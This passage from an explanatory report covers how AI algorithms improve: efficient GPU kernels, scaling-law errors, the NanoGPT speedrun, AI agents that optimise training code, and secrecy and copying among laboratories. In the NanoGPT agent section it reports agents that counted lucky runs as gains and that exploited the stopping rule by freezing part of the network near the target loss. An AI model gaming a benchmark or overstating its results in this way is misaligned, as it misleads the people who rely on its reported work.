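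Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw images, and early users had to write other calculations as drawing operations. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write general calculations for its GPUs directly. Writing a fast GPU program, or kernel, still takes rare skill, because the programmer has to decide which data to keep in each of the chip's memories at each moment. Frameworks come with kernels written by specialists, so most researchers never need to write one.

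FlashAttention, a GPU kernel that Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, speeds up Transformers by reducing how much data moves to and from the GPU's main memory. A Transformer compares every token in a text with every other and gives each pair a score. A text of 8,192 tokens produces 67 million scores, and a layer that does this 32 times in parallel needs about 4.3 GB to store them all. Ordinary code writes the scores to main memory and reads them back, so the processors spend much of their time waiting. FlashAttention works through the scores in small blocks that fit in the fast memory beside the processors, and keeps running totals instead of storing every score. The result is the same apart from rounding. During training it calculates the scores twice, because recalculating them is quicker than fetching them from main memory.

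Gains like FlashAttention's don't show up in FLOP totals, but they have been large. METR (2026) cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training a model to GPT-2's standard on fixed hardware has become about 700 times faster since 2019, while the number of operations needed has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that compounds to a factor of roughly 27 to 41. Faster execution of the same arithmetic would account for the remaining factor of about 17 to 26, or nearly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

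In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that hardware and software have set the upper limit on progress in the field for decades. He uses AlexNet as an example. Like LeCun, he considers its design old, and he gives much of the credit to engineers who made chips cheaper and wrote CUDA. He also credits the people behind Google Image Search and Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, because the makers of AlexNet's training data used the two services to find and label pictures. He asks what could have produced AlexNet ten years earlier and can't name any single thing.

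### The hardware lottery

Tools also affect which ideas researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for a long time. Researchers had the main training method by the 1980s, but neural networks need a huge number of simple multiplications at once, and the processors of the time did little in parallel. GPUs, developed largely for video games, happened to suit them. Hooker worries that specialised AI chips will make unusual ideas even more expensive to pursue.

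The Transformer looks like an obvious example of an algorithm that succeeded partly because it suited the available hardware. An LSTM reads a text in order and can't process the thousandth token until it has finished the 999th, so much of a GPU sits idle unless the LSTM processes many texts at once. During training, a Transformer processes all thousand tokens together, in large matrix multiplications that GPUs do very efficiently. Its inventors at Google gave this parallel processing as a main reason for the design.

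However, hardware can't fully explain the Transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues compared how many operations the two designs needed, regardless of how fast a chip performs them, and the Transformer still needed far fewer. If its only advantage were that it runs well on GPUs, it would not have done better on this measure.

The lottery may still have influenced the comparison, because researchers largely neglected LSTMs once Transformers had taken over. GPUs also made it practical to train the large Transformers that revealed the design's growing advantage. The hardware probably did more to speed up the Transformer's adoption, and to limit what researchers learned about the alternatives, than to make it a good design.

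People who design alternatives to the transformer now often write the software to run them as well. Without efficient software, a good design can look too slow to be worth testing. In 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, a design that carries a summary of the text forward much as an LSTM does, along with a special method for running it on GPUs.

### Benchmarks, scaling laws and speedruns

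A flawed test can mislead researchers even when no one makes an obvious mistake. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes that recent AI agents wrote. A developer that chose training methods by this score might keep a method that produces more passing fixes but no more usable ones.

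Researchers also use scaling laws as measuring tools. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model. The 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues was biased towards larger models instead of more text, partly because of a measurement error. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that the earlier group had judged short training runs by the loss partway through longer ones. The learning rate hadn't yet fallen at that point, so the loss was higher than a proper short run would have reached. Developers who followed the rule all made the same mistake, so comparing their models with each other's didn't expose it.

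The NanoGPT speedrun is a much narrower test, in which contributors compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100s. From May 2024 to April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In METR's classification of the first 77 records, made with an AI system's help, fairly simple changes account for a factor of about 21 in the 31× speed-up, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deep ideas such as the Muon optimizer. Some of the simple changes were just switches to better tools. One contributor gained 30 per cent by switching to FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that generates fast kernels for different kinds of attention, and upgrading PyTorch itself gained 8 per cent.

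Because the target never changes, the speedrun also gives some evidence about whether ideas are getting harder to find. METR estimates that a 1 per cent gain kept taking about 16 hours of labour while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Taken literally, this puts the exponent β at about zero, so progress wasn't making further percentage gains harder. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. Its estimates of hours come partly from an AI model's reading of the code and leave out the work behind ideas that contributors found in published papers.

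The speedrun's model has only 124 million parameters, so its results may not hold for large models. The list of records also omits failures. Two leading contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

### AI systems that improve code

Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to improve programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. The language models propose changes, then build on the highest-scoring correct versions in the next round. The system also keeps some variety among the programs so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

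*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes two gains on Google's own systems. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. A better way of dividing up matrix multiplications sped up a kernel for training Gemini, Google's main language model, by 23 per cent. That speedup applies only to the kernel, so if the kernel took up 5 per cent of the training time, the change would shorten training by less than 1 per cent. The 0.7 per cent saving may well be worth more because it applies to a vast number of computers.

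*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports far bigger gains on a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

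These are Anthropic's own figures for its own models. The starting code must have been quite inefficient, since a person could make it four times as fast in a day. NanoGPT's contributors needed about two days of work for each 1 per cent gain, because others had already improved the code many times. So we shouldn't expect Claude to speed up Anthropic's real training code by anything like 52×. The rise from 3× to 52× on the same task is still impressive, unless the later models had trained on very similar problems.

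### Why quick gains run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply but reaches only the low branches, while a person can reach every apple but works slowly. The share of apples left on the tree is

λ · e^(−*r_H*·*x_H* − *r_A*·*x_A*) + (1 − λ) · e^(−*r_H*·*x_H*)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach (not the λ in the law of idea production), *x_H* and *x_A* are the amounts spent on people and on AI agents, and *r_H* and *r_A* are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

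To use invented numbers, suppose agents can find 40 per cent of the improvements, and find those ten times as fast as people do for the same money (*r_A* = 1, *r_H* = 0.1).

| Budget | Left with agents only | Left with people only | Left with agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 59% |
| 5 | 60% | 61% | 48% |
| 10 | 60% | 37% | 29% |

In the model, the agents start well ahead of people but achieve almost nothing after the first few units of spending. The best plan is to spend about 1.8 units on them and the rest on people. Doubling the human effort still helps, while running the agents a second time adds almost nothing. A more capable generation of agents can find improvements that earlier ones could not, so the model predicts a jump in progress with each release instead of a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

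In Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent tried some 700 changes to a small model's training code over about two days and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of roughly 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could match about a week of professional work, but in another they say around a month, so their estimate is loose. Their model also leaves out the cost of scarce experiments and the help that agents give to people who keep working alongside them.

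### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tested the pattern by starting six AI models from a NanoGPT record of March 2026, when training took 85.56 seconds. An agent could use 32 GPUs and spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR calls the budget beyond which people are the better buy the agent's expenditure horizon. The result depends heavily on what human progress costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
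|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The best agents made the training only about 1 to 1.5 per cent faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs, because the agents had counted lucky runs as improvements.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. The rejected changes mostly exploited the rule that a run ends when the loss reaches a target. For example, one agent froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but he admired a faster way of loading training data that GPT-5.5 had found from the timings in its own logs.

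Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs. The two human contributors METR interviewed had set 25 records between them and spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on GPUs. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This is evidence that thought can replace many experiments, but only for work where an experiment takes about two minutes. METR thinks its set-up encouraged the agents to waste GPU time, so the agents could probably have managed with fewer runs.

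### Research without an automatic score

AlphaEvolve, Claude and the NanoGPT agents all tried to improve a score that a program could calculate. Much research has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research of this kind. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data no longer resembles a model's training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and GPUs for experiments.

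The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators who had predicted the outcome expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

Poor judgement explains most of the failure. One agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it got promising results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The other abandoned each hypothesis after small experiments and then concluded that no method of that kind would work. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

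The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults the human experts later found. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a reviewer to train better research agents if its judgements proved reliable. They can't tell whether it is reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

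Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers.

Anthropic describes a more successful project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The strong results in *TasteVal* likewise came from problems with quick, clear feedback. The agents therefore seem weak at judging what counts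 as a good result when no one has defined it.

This weakness may be shrinking. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked various Claude models what to do next. A separate Claude, given the outcome of each session, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers'. It rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 as better 51 per cent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time. Because the sample includes only moments when people had chosen badly, the trend is more informative than the percentages.

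### How much AI speeds up research

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Thomas Kwa argues in a METR note that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase in code implies a more than twofold gain per researcher.

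A randomized trial would be more convincing, but such trials have become difficult to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that early-2025 models slowed experienced programmers down and that newer ones seem to speed them up. However, some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to make the work much faster. Others now run several agents at once, so the time per task no longer measures their output well.

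If AI were speeding up research a great deal, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for an upturn around January 2026 in public records of discoveries. According to the results quoted in Human Progress' *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply*, discoveries of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but improvements to algorithms and code showed no dramatic change. Companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, so public records are only weak evidence about progress inside them.

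### The 9 per cent and 15 per cent estimates

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how useful AI would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or training compute. They measured ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is

(return to research) · (rise in research effort per index point) · (index points per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

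Efficiency here is measured in natural logarithms, so one unit is a 2.7-fold improvement, which they estimate adds about 6.5 points to the index. With a return to research of 1, an extra point leads to enough research to produce one more point if it raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. If it raises effort by more than that, each round adds more than the last.

The actual figure comes from spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, a gain of 9 per cent per point. At that rate, an extra point leads to about 0.6 of a point, then about 0.35, and so on, for a total of a little over two points. AI assistance would amplify progress but couldn't sustain an acceleration by itself.

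The 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to human labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one third and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by 59 per cent, or about 3 per cent per point.

The threshold is no more certain, because it depends on the return to research. The earlier estimates of that return ran from 0.4 to 2.1 if research effort triples each year, which puts the threshold between 38 per cent and 7 per cent respectively. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms improve a model just as extra training compute does. This assumption fits poorly with the evidence that the largest gains depend on scale. If compute stopped growing, better algorithms might add fewer points.

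An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would be 19 per cent per point over those eight. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. So the comparison of 9 with 15 gives a reason to doubt that such an acceleration had begun by mid-2026, but it is little evidence about the following years.

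### When a tool becomes a researcher

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says observers disagree over whether AI is in the first stage of improving itself or is still an ordinary tool used by human researchers. The share of code that AI writes can't settle this, because a tool can automate part of a researcher's work without being a researcher. PyTorch, for example, has long done the differentiation that researchers once did by hand.

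Cunningham and colleagues offer a more useful criterion, which counts research as automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' for the same cost. An agent that met it would have no expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT test, because people wouldn't produce better results at any budget. Two such agents would also be worth about as much as two people. The agents METR tested met this criterion only for the first few thousand dollars, and those Kirgis and colleagues tested didn't meet it at all.

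Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even if people still had to choose the direction. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and most of the work in between is scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. The NanoGPT records support this view, since simple changes produced most of the speed-up. The evidence is less favourable at large scale, because Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gain in pretraining to two changes. An agent that could do everything except think of those two would have missed most of the progress. But developers got most of the Transformer's benefit by making it bigger, which took a great deal of the engineering that agents now do well.

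AI could also match researchers in one part of the work while another part still limits overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider a process with two computing costs, only one of which AI can reduce. If the costs start out equal and AI cuts one by 90 per cent, the total falls by 45 per cent. Eliminating that cost entirely would only halve the original total. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes little computing, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, where a laboratory may need a large training run to test an idea.

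## Published results, copied methods and trade secrets

A laboratory can skip an experiment if someone else has already run it and published the result. A careful comparison of two optimizers at 10²² FLOP costs about $83,000, but once one team publishes it, every other team can learn the result by reading the paper. Economists call knowledge non-rival because everyone can use it at once, unlike a chip or an hour of a researcher's time.

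Companies can still keep non-rival knowledge to themselves. A patent gives its owner exclusive rights for about 20 years, but the owner has to publish how the invention works. A trade secret can last indefinitely, but it gives weaker protection. American law forbids rivals to steal it but lets them use the same method if they discover it themselves. Secrecy is often more practical for a training method, because a patent owner can rarely find out whether a competitor used the patented method to train its model.

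### How a method gets from one laboratory to another

A paper describes an idea and the evidence for it, and released code specifies many details the paper leaves vague. Some companies also release a model's weights, the values of its parameters after training. Anyone can run these open-weight models, study their architecture and train them further, but the weights don't reveal what data or settings produced them.

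Staff who change employers take much more knowledge with them, because they know which ideas worked, which failed and how far to trust each result. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer had eight authors, and all of them had left Google by 2023, seven to start companies and one to join OpenAI. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* calls salaries for AI talent astronomical and argues that companies are paying for a myth of lone geniuses, when science is done by teams. If so, a single recruit brings only part of what a team knows.

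Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Inside a company, the student can learn from the probability the teacher gives every possible next token, while a rival who buys access to the teacher usually sees only the text. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Byrnes proposes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this is the main reason the computing needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines trains a model on new material, which erases some of its old behaviour, and then uses the earlier version as a teacher to restore it.

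### Mixture of experts, from paper to general use

The mixture of experts goes back to a 1991 proposal to divide a task among specialised networks. In January 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a version for language models. They put thousands of small networks, called experts, between the layers of an LSTM, and another network chose a few of them for each token. Google used experts in a 600-billion-parameter Transformer in June 2020. In January 2021 it published the design and code for the Switch Transformer, which was simpler because it sent each token to one expert.

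The method took almost three more years to come into general use. In December 2023 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mixtral, which had eight experts in each layer and used two of them for each token. DeepSeek published a variant with many smaller experts in January 2024 and used it in V3 that December. By August 2025, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and OpenAI had all released open-weight models with experts.

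The Transformer spread much faster. Google published it in June 2017, OpenAI used it for the first GPT model a year later, and Google released the weights of its BERT model in late 2018. Nobody had kept the mixture of experts secret, so its delay must have had other causes. Mixture-of-experts models were difficult to train stably and needed fast connections between many chips, and the saving mattered less when models were small. Each company still had to do a great deal of engineering before it could benefit from the published method.

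Companies that adopt a method may also improve it. Byrnes guesses that mixture of experts gave a gain of about 2× before DeepSeek refined it and about 3× afterward. He also describes a 2019 method for handling long texts that saved a great deal of memory but made models somewhat worse. Later designs, most recently DeepSeek's, recovered most of the lost quality without using much more memory.

### What laboratories still publish

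OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its sources of text and the compute used to train it. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld all of these, along with the architecture and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, dataset size or training time of several of their largest systems. Without a parameter count, outsiders have trouble working out how efficient a company's methods are.

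Meanwhile, most other AI researchers have become more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used language models to check what 56,800 papers from five leading conferences disclosed (*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, 2026). Among papers reporting experiments, the share with both public code and public data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. The number of papers also grew tenfold, so far more usable results now appear each year than when the leading companies published freely. But the sample excludes work that companies never submitted.

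Coakley and colleagues estimate that outsiders could reproduce 64 per cent of the 2024 papers, up from 28 per cent in 2014. This estimate is shaky because they didn't repeat any experiments. They assumed that 86 per cent of papers with public code and data could be reproduced, based on an earlier study in which six out of seven such papers were. With so small a sample, the true rate for such papers could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 97 per cent.

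Laboratories that still publish complete recipes have become more important as a result. DeepSeek releases weights and detailed accounts of its architecture and engineering, though not its training data. The non-profit Ai2 goes further with Olmo, releasing the data, the code and versions of the model saved during training. Other researchers can start from any of these saved versions and change one thing, without first building a competent model of their own. The recipes don't include what the leading companies have learned from much larger training runs.

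### How much knowledge is private

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the advantage that companies get from methods of their own. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Leaving out a constant, their formula is

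ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = 0.79 · log₁₀ *C* + period + company + remainder

Here *y* is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and *C* is its training compute. A company effect of 0.79 is therefore equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. The period effect represents progress shared by all developers, and between early 2023 and late 2024 it was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

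Compute accounted for 32 per cent of the variation between models and company effects for 14 per cent, while almost half remained unexplained. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range turned compute into test scores about 40 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. If a company had a secret that reliably multiplied its efficiency, its models should probably differ less.

Some of the "secret sauce" isn't secret. Mertens and colleagues include good datasets and teacher models in it, and in 2023 Microsoft publicly described training its small Phi models partly on textbook-like material written by larger models. Microsoft's factor of 60 may owe more to distillation than to hidden methods.

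Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to compute. The top model was Llama 2 70B in the first year of their data and GPT-4.5 at the end. The left side of the formula rose by 2.5 from one to the other. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company effects 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the formula predicts for an OpenAI model with that much compute.

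These figures are least reliable for the most secretive companies, because their compute is itself a guess. The formula gives OpenAI an advantage of about 10×, but the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.2× to 550×, so OpenAI could have extraordinary private methods or none. The study assumes about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's ranges for chip numbers and training time imply only 1 to 6 × 10²⁶ if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. With a tenth of the assumed compute and the same coefficients, the contribution from compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and most of the puzzling −1.3 would disappear. Compute would still be the largest contributor, as it was when Mertens and colleagues excluded the guessed figures. Their main results also leave out reasoning models.

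### How quickly followers catch up

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. The lag is six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score. An earlier estimate, which used data from January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

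Both versions may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder to raise the public scores, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on another test.

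Followers also use less compute. Epoch AI scores GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150 on its Capabilities Index and speculatively estimates its training compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scored 148 with about one eleventh of that compute.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI, measured this effect across many models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it found the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before, and fitted a line through them. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall in required compute each year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. MIRI expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

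The interval is wide because a few models can determine the slope. Grok 3, for which xAI used an enormous amount of compute, was the first model at one level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with apparently far less compute, though nobody had invented a vastly better method in that week. Later models have also had more training on material like the tests, and many use more compute on each answer, which the measure doesn't count.

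Followers can catch up quickly even if the leaders' methods improve slowly. They know that the goal is reachable, can read whatever others have published and can train on answers from the leaders' models. The shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found, averaged over all developers, works out to only about 3.5× a year. MIRI's figure is a reasonable guide to how soon others will be able to afford today's best abilities, but it is a poor measure of how fast the best methods are improving.

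### Whether followers copy data or methods

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that open models catch up so fast because data is the main source of progress. Followers can distill data from a leader's public service, but they can't copy training tricks, hyperparameters or small architecture changes that way. If those produced most of the progress, catching up would be harder than it is.

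The claim that followers can copy data makes sense given how companies now produce it. In reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task before training on the ones a checker accepts. Patel sees this as a way of turning compute into data. A rival who buys the good answers doesn't pay for the failed attempts. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $200,000.

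But Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distilled answers are only the start of a long process. Followers use them mostly in an early stage of training, when the model learns to imitate worked examples. They typically collect answers to about a million prompts, and writing good prompts is often the hardest part. They have to get around restrictions on the service to get the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. They then still have to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning.

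Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. He notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Teams behind fully open recipes, including Olmo's, have struggled to improve them by switching to stronger teachers. Distillation probably helps most when a company enters a field where it has few examples of its own, such as advanced physics.

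Patel is right that nobody can work out a learning rate from a model's answers. But his argument also depends on tricks not reaching followers in other ways, and they clearly do. Employees take some with them when they leave, and others, like the mixture of experts, were public all along.

Rivals can also rediscover a method once they know that something works. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without publishing the training method, and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and explained how it had trained the model by reinforcement learning. On the same day, Moonshot described a similar approach for its Kimi k1.5. R1 didn't fully catch up with OpenAI, and OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, so this isn't a pure case of rediscovery. It still looks more like the spread of a method than of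 data, because outsiders couldn't see o1's raw reasoning, the data that mattered most.

A short lag is therefore poor evidence about whether data or methods matter more. Followers could have caught up just as fast if methods mattered more, as long as the important ones were published. The two changes that account for most of the measured gain in pretraining, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, both appeared in public papers. Patel may still be right about the importance of data, but experiments that vary data and methods separately are better evidence. Testing his explanation of the lag would require comparing followers that have the same compute but differ in whether they distil.

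### What papers leave out

Papers mostly report what worked. If one idea in twenty succeeds, a team that reads only about the success may repeat many of the other nineteen experiments. One experiment at 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000, so a list of the nineteen failures could save the team up to $266,000. Someone hired from a rival can provide much of that list in conversation. The list can also be misleading, since an idea may have failed because of a bug or a badly tuned setting.

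In a discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one commenter argues that many inventions actually come from trial and error, which the papers presenting them replace with a neat story. If that's right, a reader who wants to extend a method learns too little about why its inventors chose that version over the alternatives.

Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, such as recognising from the shape of a loss curve that a run is about to fail. Even published code doesn't transfer all of it. Coakley and colleagues cite one group that managed to run the code for only 48 per cent of 601 computer-science papers that had shared it, and another that reproduced 63 per cent of 255 papers by rewriting the algorithms from scratch. In 2024, fewer than 2 per cent of the conference papers documented all seven items that Coakley and colleagues checked for, including hardware,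 software versions and experimental settings.

### Whether secrecy slows the whole field

In principle, secrecy could slow progress greatly. If λ, the exponent on research effort, is 0.5, five equal companies that pooled all their findings would at first progress about 2.2 times as fast as they would if they shared none. Complete secrecy would therefore slow each company by 55 per cent, or by 38 per cent if λ is 0.3.

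In practice, secrecy is much less complete. If findings reach rivals after about four months, and rivals don't waste much effort duplicating the research in the meantime, the followers stay four months behind but improve at nearly the same rate as they would with open publication. Secrecy also benefits the field because, as with spillovers between chipmakers, a company that can't keep any of the gain from its research has less reason to pay for it.

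Progress has not obviously slowed since labs began publishing less. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by about 13 points a year from then until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. But compute and staff grew enormously over the same years, and that growth could have hidden a substantial loss from reduced publication.

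Secrecy more clearly affects who leads. The large companies can use everything that universities and open developers publish, while publishing less of their own work. FlashAttention and Mamba, for example, both came from researchers outside the leading AI companies. A university group without the compute to rediscover a private method may work for years on a problem that a company has already solved.

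How long such a lead lasts depends partly on how people measure it. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a leader with a follower whose effective compute grows more slowly. The gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100, even if the leader's faster growth comes partly from private methods. But the gap can last forever on a measure without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

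Secrecy would delay other developers more if new methods needed larger experiments. Many laboratories could afford to repeat the small experiments behind the Transformer. If the typical new method takes 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, as recent trends imply for 2028, only a few companies will be able to rediscover it, and everyone else will have to wait to learn it from a paper, a former employee or an open model.

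## Algorithms and chip processes compared, input by input

Code for a new training method will run on almost any AI company's computers. A recipe for making chips is much less useful to a factory with different machines, because much of it consists of settings for particular machines. Chipmakers also find it harder than AI companies do to increase most of their other inputs, or to copy them from rivals.

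| Input | Algorithms: what it is | How fast it can grow | Can rivals copy it? | Chips: what it is | How fast it can grow | Can rivals copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Researchers, engineers, experts who write training data | Staff grew 2–3× a year at leading companies | No, but they can hire them | Engineers at chipmakers and suppliers | Research effort grew about 7% a year | No, and much of their skill concerns particular machines |
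| Apparatus | General-purpose AI chips | About 3.3× a year recently | No, but they can rent the same kind | Scanners, etching and inspection machines | A new factory takes 18–24 months | No, and few companies make them |
| Materials or data | Text, worked examples, training environments | Quickly for existing text, slowly for expert work | Yes, almost free, if they can get it | Wafers, gases, resist, masks | As fast as suppliers expand | No, each factory uses up its own |
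| Trial runs | Training runs of minutes to months | With the stock of AI chips | The results, usually | Test wafers that take weeks to months | With available machine time | The results, in part |
| Production experience | Lessons from final runs and customers' use | With each new model | Partly, by hiring staff | Failed chips and measurements from volume production | With cumulative output | A rival's chip adds about 30% as much as one's own |
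| Shared knowledge | Papers, code, open-weight models | As fast as others publish | Yes | Papers, patents, suppliers' advice | As fast as others publish | Ideas yes, complete recipes rarely |

The growth rates for AI companies cover a few recent years, while those for chips cover decades, so the table probably exaggerates the difference between them. It also doesn't show that AI laboratories depend on chipmakers for their main equipment.

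### How long one trial takes

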